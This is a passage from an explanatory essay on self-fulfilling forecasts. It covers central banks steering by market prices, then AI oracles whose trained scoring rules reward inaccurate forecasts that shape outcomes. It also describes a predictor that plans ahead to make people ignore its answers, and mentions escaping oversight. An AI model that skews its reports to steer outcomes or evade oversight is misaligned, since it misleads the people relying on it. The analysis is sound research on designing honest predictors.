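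Because the Fed cancels trades at the rates it doesn't choose, traders can manipulate its choice, much as forecasters could in the last section when nobody tested their forecasts for the actions not taken. Suppose a trader who would profit from a rate of 2.5% places a huge order to buy at 2.25%. The orders at 2.25% no longer balance, so the Fed picks another rate and cancels her order at no cost to her. Honest traders have little reason to place the opposite order, since they expect growth to be on target at 2.25% and so expect no profit. To prevent this, the Fed would probably have to limit the size of orders or look for a sudden surge of orders at one rate.

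Sumner reports that the economist Robin Hanson, an expert on prediction markets, prefers the auction. Sumner still prefers his original proposal because the auction requires the Fed to choose an instrument in advance. If the Fed chose the interest rate, the orders might not balance at any rate of zero or above, for example in a deep slump. Under the original proposal, traders can look at whatever they find informative.

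### Would anyone trade in time?

Garrison and White (1997), in *Can Monetary Stabilization Policy Be Improved by CPI Futures Targeting*, raised two objections to an earlier version of Sumner's plan that used consumer prices. First, nobody has a reason to trade until it is too late for the money supply to adjust. While the bank holds the price fixed, a trader loses nothing by waiting and learns more about the economy. Second, the central bank has no effective budget constraint, presumably because it can pay for its losses with money it creates.

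Sumner accepts that waiting would be a problem for his main proposal, though not for the other designs. He suggests using daily figures and targets, so that each contract would be open for a much shorter time. Analysts could estimate nominal GDP for each day by averaging the figures for neighbouring months, and the Fed could raise its target by 0.01% a day, or 3.65% a year.

He is less convincing on what happens if nobody trades. He says a lack of trading would mean the market expects growth to be on target, or close enough not to matter. He compares this to the gold standard, when the US Treasury promised to buy and sell gold at $20.67 an ounce and so set the price even in a year when nobody took up the offer. But if traders have a reason to wait, a quiet market may only mean that they are waiting, and the money supply would then stay unchanged while a slump approached.

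Cowen (1997), in *Should Central Banks Target CPI Futures*, warned that under various conditions traders would break the fixed price and bankrupt the central bank, the bank would end up playing strategic games with them, or the system would collapse into ordinary discretion. In Sumner's example, traders could shrink the monetary base by $10 billion by buying only $10 million of contracts, which would take less than $1 million in cash at his suggested deposit of about 10 cents per contract. Other traders could profit by selling if the base became too small, but they would have to act quickly and be willing to take the risk.

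Sumner has also answered an objection based on Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a statistic stops being useful once policy makers target it. In *Noah Smith criticizes NGDP futures targeting*, a post on his blog The Money Illusion, Sumner reports Smith's argument that the link between contract prices and expected nominal GDP would break down once the Fed targeted those prices. Sumner replies that no such market exists yet, so there is no link to break. This reply is weak, because the law could apply as soon as the market opened. His better reply is that nobody had proposed the policy Smith was criticizing.

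### The hall of mirrors

Central banks have not adopted any of these plans, but they watch bond and share prices while investors watch the central banks. In a 2004 speech, Bernanke said that trying to meet the market's expectations "quickly degenerates into a hall of mirrors". Mester (2020), then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, repeated the warning in *Hall of Mirrors*, saying that asset prices become less informative if policy makers worry too much about surprising the markets.

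Share prices rose in July 2010, and some observers thought that investors were expecting the Fed to ease policy. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that the rebound had improved financial conditions and that some Fed officials were wary of taking new steps. In *Mr. Bernanke*, another post on The Money Illusion, Sumner pointed out that if prices rise because investors expect the Fed to act, and the Fed does nothing because prices have risen, the rise prevents the easing it was based on. He doubted that hopes of easing were the main reason for the rally, so the episode shows only how steering by market forecasts could go wrong.

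Morris and Shin (2005) describe the bank's position as a dilemma between managing market prices and learning from them. The dilemma would disappear if the bank knew everything, because it would then only have to tell investors what it knew. In their 2018 paper, they model what happens when the bank does not know everything.

Each trader in the 2018 model has her own estimate of the state of the economy and also hears a conventional wisdom that all traders share. The bank sets its policy as a weighted average, with weight λ on the average of the traders' choices and 1 − λ on its own survey data. Traders' private errors cancel out over a large market, so if they all acted only on their own estimates, the average choice would be exactly right. But traders also want to match the bank's decision. They know that the bank partly follows the average trader, who is influenced by the conventional wisdom,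 so they give the conventional wisdom too much weight.

In Morris and Shin's numerical example, the traders' private estimates are twice as precise as the conventional wisdom or the survey, and traders care only about matching the bank. They then give their own information a weight of 2(1 − λ)/(1 + 2(1 − λ)). The last column follows from Morris and Shin's formula for the bank's loss.

| Weight the bank gives the market (λ) | Weight traders give their own information | Bank's expected squared error |
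|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

If the bank follows the market completely, traders ignore what they know and repeat the conventional wisdom, which the bank then follows. It does no better than if it had used only its survey. The best weight to put on the market forecast is 0.63.

A bank that cannot commit in advance will choose a weight of about 0.71, which gives a worse result. Once traders have acted, the bank does better by relying on them a little more, but traders foresee this and rely less on their own information. Morris and Shin therefore think a bank should bind itself to a rule that limits how far it follows the market.

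The result depends on the bank not correcting for the conventional wisdom. If the bank could measure it, it could subtract its influence and make its own error as small as it liked, though not zero. Morris and Shin do not think this is realistic, because market fashions pass quickly compared with the time it takes to set policy.

Morris and Shin offer inflation swaps as a possible real case. In an inflation swap, one side pays a fixed sum each year and the other pays an amount that depends on actual inflation, so the fixed rate seems to show what inflation investors expect. From about 2014 this rate moved closely with ordinary bond yields. If investors thought the central bank would ease policy whenever the swap rate fell, they would buy bonds as soon as it fell, and yields would fall with it. But the two rates might also have moved together because investors who wanted bond-like income bought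 the fixed payments. Morris and Shin leave open how much this buying contributed.

Shin (2017), in *Is there a risk of snapback in long-dated yields*, suggests a more general reason for caution. A market price results from many people's trades and need not match what any of them believes, even though people talk about the market as if it were a person with foresight.

### When both sides learn from each other

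In the cases so far, the bank's response pushes inflation back towards the target. The bank and investors can also lead each other to err in the same direction. *The Natural Rate of Interest Through a Hall of Mirrors* (Rungcharoenkitkul and Winkler, 2023) studies the natural rate of interest, the rate at which policy neither stimulates nor slows the economy. Nobody can observe this rate, so the bank and investors each try to learn it from what the other does.

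Suppose the bank cuts its rate by one point in an ordinary recession, and each side treats half of any move by the other as news about the natural rate. Investors lower their estimate of the natural rate by half a point, and bond yields fall by the same amount. The bank treats half of that fall as news, so it lowers its own estimate by a quarter of a point and cuts its rate by another quarter. If this continues, investors' estimate ends up two thirds of a point lower and the bank's a third of a point lower, although the natural rate never changed. This happens because neither side recognises that it is partly seeing the effect of its own actions.

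In Rungcharoenkitkul and Winkler's model, such beliefs also shift the natural rate, so the forecasts are partly self-fulfilling. They find that this could explain the fall in the natural rate after 2008 even if nothing fundamental had changed, though the model doesn't rule out other explanations. They also find that a burst of inflation followed by higher interest rates could raise the natural rate again.

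### Interest rates in official projections

The Bank of England's published projections involve a narrower version of the loop. *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy* (Woodford, 2007) describes the Bank as adjusting its interest rate until its own projection shows inflation of 2% two years ahead. The Bank avoids Bernanke and Woodford's non-existence result because it targets a forecast that its staff make with their own models and judgement. But the staff have to assume some path for interest rates. In the main charts of the May 2007 report, they assumed the path that investors expected, which depends on investors' guesses about what the Bank will do.

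Readers therefore have to interpret the charts. Suppose investors expect rates to stay at 5%, and the Bank projects inflation of 2.4% in two years on that assumption. Readers can infer that the Bank thinks 5% is too low. If investors then come to expect 5.5% and the next projection is 2%, the first projection was wrong as a forecast of inflation but correct about what would happen if rates stayed at 5%. Faust and Leeper call such projections a coded message to the public and think the code is too complex to make policy transparent.

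An inflation projection of 2% two years ahead doesn't show that the market's interest-rate path is the right one, because a high rate that soon falls and a moderate rate that stays constant might both produce that projection. If the Bank accepted any path that passed this test, investors would in effect be choosing its policy. Woodford proposes a fuller test that also considers projections for nearer dates and for the real economy.

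Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, publishes its own projected path for interest rates instead. Woodford (2013), in *Forward Guidance by Inflation-Targeting Central Banks*, considers this a natural next step. Readers no longer have to work out from the inflation projection whether the bank agrees with investors. But the bank has to forecast its own decisions, and investors may treat the published path as a promise.

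Bernanke returned to the question in 2024, in a review of forecasting commissioned by the Bank of England. He recommended that the Bank give less prominence to its central projection based on market interest rates and also publish alternative scenarios. Unlike a single projection based on market rates, scenarios can show how the Bank would respond if the economy took a different course.

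## What should an AI predictor output when no forecast would be accurate?

In the outbreak example, an AI predictor that must give one number might output 50%, switch between 80% and 10%, or always output 80%, depending on how its designers trained it. None of these numbers is the true chance once the authority has read it. This matters to AI researchers because some hope to build very capable systems as oracles that only answer questions, and these would still affect the world if people acted on their answers.

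### Training for the best score

Suppose the designers announce each forecast, see whether an outbreak comes, and train the predictor to minimize its average squared penalty. As calculated in the first section, the best forecast is then 50%, with an expected penalty of 0.25. So the predictor announces 50%, although the true chance of an outbreak once it does is 10%.

This answer protects the city, but its expected penalty is only slightly lower than the 0.2506 for a forecast of 49.9%, which would leave the city with an 80% risk. If the authority's threshold were 60%, the forecast with the lowest expected penalty would be just under 60%, at about 0.20 compared with 0.34 for a forecast of 60%, and the authority would never restrict. For any forecast above 50%, the predictor's penalty is lower if an outbreak happens than if it doesn't.

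Designers can limit a predictor to a short list of answers, which gives it fewer ways to influence people. But the choice of list can determine what happens to the city. If the predictor may announce only 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, trial and error leads it to 50%, and the authority restricts. If it may announce only 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, its best answer is 40%, which has a penalty of 0.32, compared with 0.34 for 60%, and the authority does nothing.

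A longer list of candidate forecasts is more likely to contain one that improves the score in a way nobody intended. Suppose a forecast below 1% led the city to stop testing, so that nobody recorded any outbreaks. The penalty would then be almost zero, and a predictor that tried every number would find that forecast.

### Why a proper scoring rule does not help

Oesterheld and colleagues show that the score also favours inaccurate forecasts when the response is smooth and an accurate forecast exists. Proper scoring rules guarantee honesty only if the forecast cannot affect the outcome. Otherwise, the forecaster may score better by making the outcome easier to predict, as with the biased coin in the first section.

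For the squared penalty, the expected penalty is p² − 2p·r(p) + r(p). If the best forecast lies between 0 and 1, the slope of this expression is zero there, which gives

p − r(p) = r′(p)(p − ½),

where r′(p) is the slope of the response function. The error of the best forecast therefore equals the slope times the forecast's distance from one half. The best forecast is accurate only if it happens to be 50%, or if a small change in it would not affect the outcome.

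For the biased coin, the slope is 0.1 and the best forecast is 75%. That forecast is 25 points from one half, so its error is 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 points.

No other strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem. Under such a rule, honesty is the only best policy when forecasts have no effect on the outcome. For any such rule and any forecast between 0 and 1, Oesterheld and colleagues show that some mild response makes that forecast the only accurate one but gives a different forecast a better score. They also prove that if the response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability is zero that the best-scoring forecast is both accurate and strictly between 0 and 1.

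The errors are small when forecasts have little influence. The formula limits the error to half the steepest slope, because no forecast is more than 50 points from 50%. For the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, a similar calculation limits the error to about 0.22 times that slope. If a ten-point rise in the forecast never moves the true chance by more than one point, the error is at most 5 points by the first limit and about 2 by the second.

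With only two possible outcomes, designers can reduce the error further by changing the scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a rule whose stakes grow with the forecast p in proportion to e^(Kp), which keeps the error to at most the slope divided by K. If the slope may be as high as one half, keeping the error within one percentage point requires a K of 50. A small misreport then loses about 4,000 times as much score when the true chance is two thirds as when it is one half, so a system trained this way might predict chances near one half much less carefully. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has extremely uneven stakes. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

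The exponential rule also rewards the predictor for making the event likely. In the bank run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% were all accurate, but this rule gives the highest score to 90%, which brings on the run. A mirror image of the rule gives the highest score to 10%. The designers' choice of scoring rule therefore also determines which outcome the predictor has a reason to bring about.

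These limits on the error assume a smooth response, so they do not apply to the outbreak example. Every forecast there misses by more than 30 points, and the rule only determines which side of the threshold the forecast falls on. The exponential rule favours a forecast just under 50%, which leads to a risk of 80%, and its mirror image favours a forecast of 50%, which leads to a risk of 10%.

To estimate the errors in smoother cases, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 1,000 random linear responses with five possible outcomes, and 948 of the runs finished. On average, the report with the best squared score was 0.10 away from the true chances, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of five probabilities. That is about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of the runs, the error was equivalent to moving about ten points or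 more. Real responses may not be linear, so these figures are only a first estimate.

### Ignoring the forecast's influence

The designers could instead retrain the predictor on observed outcomes without rewarding it for changing them. If its forecasts settle, they settle on an accurate value, and if several values would be accurate, the starting point determines which one they reach. Oesterheld and colleagues think such a system could be safer, because its forecasts are honest and it does not choose between accurate forecasts to serve a goal.

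In the outbreak example, the retrained forecasts either alternate between 80% and 10% or hover around 50%, so whether a city gets restrictions depends on when it requests a forecast.

Even when forecasts settle, they may end up far from what the designers wanted to know. Suppose a town would buy 1,000 loaves a day, and its bakery bakes exactly as many loaves as a predictor says it will sell, but one loaf in a hundred burns. A forecast of 1,000 leads to sales of 990, a forecast of 990 leads to sales of about 980, and so on. Each forecast is only 1% too high, but after 69 rounds sales have halved, and the only accurate forecast is zero. If the baker made two spare loaves for every hundred, the forecasts would climb back to 1,000, even though the town's demand had not changed.

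It is hard to tell in advance whether a trained system will account for its own influence. Rubi and Johannes, who also worked on the scoring rules paper, point out that historical training data contain no cases where the predictor's answer changed the outcome. A model that accounts for its influence and one that ignores it can therefore fit the data equally well and differ only after release. They would prefer a "consequence-blind" oracle, which chooses its answer without considering the answer's effects, but they know of no training method that makes one more likely.

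What the predictor outputs also depends on whether it chooses each answer separately or considers how one answer affects the next. In the outbreak example, the best penalty for a single city is 0.25. If the authority restricted every city regardless of the forecast, the predictor could accurately announce 10%, with a penalty of 0.09. If the authority never restricted, it could announce 80%, with a penalty of 0.16. A predictor that planned ahead would therefore lower its penalties by getting the authority to ignore its forecasts. Rubi and Johannes think many training methods may produce systems that consider each answer separately, but they are not sure.

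### Predicting what would happen if nobody read the answer

Stuart Armstrong proposed a counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer until after the event. In the outbreak example, the authority does nothing if it hears no forecast, so the oracle's answer is 80%.

Rubi and Johannes describe training such an oracle only on a small random share of its answers, which designers hide until the outcomes are known. Suppose 100 cities ask for a forecast and the system hides five of the answers. The authority does nothing in those five cities, and about four of them have outbreaks, so the system learns to answer 80%. It cannot improve its score by influencing the other 95 cities, because it isn't scored on them. In those 95, the authority sees the 80% forecast and imposes restrictions, and nine or ten have outbreaks.

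Under this method, the five cities without a forecast have three or four more outbreaks than they would have had with restrictions. The system also learns slowly, because only one city in twenty provides training data.

The method stops working if people see the answers meant to be hidden. Rubi and Johannes expect people who get no answer to ask again, perhaps in different words. Suppose every city whose answer is hidden asks again and reads "80%". These cities restrict, so only 10% of the cases the system learns from have outbreaks, and it begins to answer "10%". Cities that read "10%" do not restrict, outbreaks follow in 80% of them, and the system returns to "80%", repeating the earlier cycle.

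The same problem can arise with several oracles. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking their own oracle about semiconductor prices, with each oracle ignoring its own influence but allowing for the other's. In the outbreak example, suppose two health agencies run copies of one counterfactual oracle, and the authority restricts if either agency announces 50% or more. If both copies predict 80%, both are wrong, because with either answer hidden, the other would still trigger restrictions and the risk would be 10%. If both predict 10%, both are wrong, because there would be no restrictions and the risk would be 80%. Two copies that always agree therefore have no accurate answer.

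Designers could also ask the oracle to predict what would happen in a world where it does not exist. But people in that world might build another oracle and ask it instead. A world in which nobody could build one would be very different from ours, and designers could not collect outcomes from it for training.

Rubi and Johannes also suggest asking the oracle what would happen if a simple forecaster with fixed answers replaced it. In the outbreak example, the oracle's answer would depend entirely on the substitute. The oracle would answer 80% if the substitute always said 30%, and 10% if the substitute always said 60%.

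### Is an answer about an unread forecast useful?

Heitzig objects that a question about what would happen without a forecast has a false premise once someone reads the answer (see the section on silence). In his example, a founder wants to know whether her startup will succeed, which depends partly on what she and her investors believe. The startup's chance of success without any forecast does not answer her question.

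A defender of counterfactual questions can reply that the answer is still true of the case it describes, and that some readers need to know about that case. The authority needs to know the risk without restrictions to decide whether to impose them. The counterfactual answer puts that risk at 80%, which is still correct after the authority has imposed restrictions. In the same way, a doctor can tell a vaccinated patient how high her risk would have been without the vaccine. But a hospital that is hiring staff needs to know the city's actual risk, which is now 10%.

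The counterfactual answer depends on what the authority does when it receives no forecast. Suppose it imposes restrictions as a precaution. The answer is then 10%, but an authority that follows its usual rule will lift the restrictions when it reads this, raising the risk to 80%. The answer is true but misleading because it doesn't mention that the restrictions kept the risk low.

Heitzig is right that a counterfactual answer does not tell the founder what she asked, but it can still help someone decide whether to act. The system would have to state clearly that its number applies only if nobody reads the forecast, and say what people would do in that case. This would be half of a conditional forecast, since it would leave out what happens if people do read it.

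### What Scientist AI does about its own influence

Heitzig reports that Bengio, Fornasiere and others have suggested restricting oracles to counterfactual questions. In the 2026 paper on Scientist AI, a design first proposed in 2025, Bengio and colleagues instead let the system answer questions about the effects of its own answers.

The predictive part of the system learns from a fixed set of records. It treats the release of an answer as an action and estimates what would follow, so in effect it estimates the response function. In the outbreak example, it could estimate that the risk would be 10% if the system announced 80%, and 80% if the system announced 30%. Each of these conditional risks has one correct value, so predicting them is not circular.

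The circularity arises when the other part, which Bengio and colleagues call the Scaffold, has to choose a number to release. It looks for a number that would still be the system's estimate after release. If there are several, it chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest risk of harm. If there are none, it can release a number with about the smallest error.

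In the outbreak example, that number is just under 50% (127/256, or about 49.6%, if the system uses eight binary digits), and announcing it makes the risk 80%. A system that minimized its squared penalty would announce 50%, and the risk would be 10%. Both rules seem reasonable and their forecasts differ by less than half a percentage point, but the first leaves the city with eight times the risk.

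The designers could write a rule that favours the safer number. For example, the Scaffold could release whichever number with an error below 45 points makes an outbreak least likely. It would then announce a number from 50% to just under 55%, and the authority would impose restrictions. Bengio and colleagues allow rules based on estimated harm, though their example is a choice between accurate forecasts. Here, such a rule would protect the city by telling it something false, which is hard to reconcile with a design meant to be honest.

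### Training without a reward for consequences

Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that depends on what happens after the system releases an answer. This rules out rewarding the predictor for the effects of its answers and using results after release to choose between trained versions. The second restriction matters even if no version has learned to influence anyone. If engineers tried ten versions in a few hundred cities each and kept the one with the lowest penalty, they would tend to keep one that answered about 50%.

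Designers may add what happened after release to the records that a later version learns from. In the outbreak example, they would have to record the announcement and the restrictions as well as the outcome. The next version could then learn what restrictions do from a record that the system announced 80%, the authority imposed restrictions and no outbreak followed. Given the outcomes alone, it would learn only that a tenth of cities have outbreaks. It would then announce 10%, and the cycle would begin. Bengio and colleagues also suggest creating small test cases in which an answer affects the outcome and adding the results to the records.

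They argue that this kind of training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Their proof groups predictors by how far they are from the training target. Suppose that in every group, at most one predictor in a million is dangerous before training, and that training raises this share at most a hundredfold. The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most 1 in 10,000. They give reasons to expect both numbers to be small in practice, but nobody can compute them directly.

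The main reason is that the harms they have in mind, such as escaping human oversight, would require many coordinated errors. This does not protect the city in the outbreak example, where a single answer slightly below the threshold leaves it at an 80% risk. The training rules remove the predictor's incentive to aim for a particular outcome, but any number it releases still leads to one outcome or the other, so the designers have to choose the rule that picks the number.

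Heitzig offers his method for choosing a set of probabilities, here "10% or 80%", as such a rule. The Scaffold currently releases one answer at a time, so its designers would have to change it to allow sets. He also suggests estimating harm as a range. If the limit were 10% and the system put the risk of harm between 4% and 12%, it could pass the decision to a person instead of relying on a single estimate of 8%.

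### Comparing the possible outputs

The table compares the outputs for the outbreak example. Except where it says otherwise, the authority does nothing when it hears no forecast.

| Output | What happens next | Is it true? | How much the predictor can choose the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "50%" | The authority restricts, and the risk is 10% | No, it is 40 points too high | A lot, if it could also have said "49.9%" |
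| "49.9%" | The authority does nothing, and the risk is 80% | No, it is 30 points too low | A lot, if it could also have said "50%" |
| "49.9%" or "50%", drawn by lot with odds of 4 to 3 | The authority restricts three cities in seven, and half of all cities have outbreaks | Wrong in every city, right on average | None, if the designers fix the odds |
| "10% or 80%" | The risk is 80% if the authority acts on the lower figure and 10% if it acts on the higher | Yes, if the authority either restricts fully or does nothing | None, if a fixed rule determines the set |
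| Silence | The risk is 80%, or 10% if the authority knows that silence means no forecast is accurate | It makes no claim | A lot if it decides case by case, none under a fixed rule |
| "80% without restrictions, 10% with them" | The authority can choose the lower risk | Yes, whatever the authority does | Little, unless it misstates the risk of an action that nobody takes |
| "80% if nobody reads this" | The authority restricts if it applies its rule to the figure, and the risk is 10% | Yes, but only of the unread case | Little, if it learns only from answers that stay hidden |

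If the system can accurately predict the effect of restrictions, the conditional pair, one forecast with restrictions and one without, is the best of these options for the authority because both figures stay true whatever the authority decides. If the authority's form has room for only one number, the nearest substitute is the counterfactual figure of 80%, clearly labelled as such, provided the authority would impose no restrictions without a forecast.

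The hospital can wait until the authority has decided and then ask again. If the authority will keep its restrictions regardless of the next forecast, the risk no longer depends on what the system outputs, and an output of 10% will be accurate.
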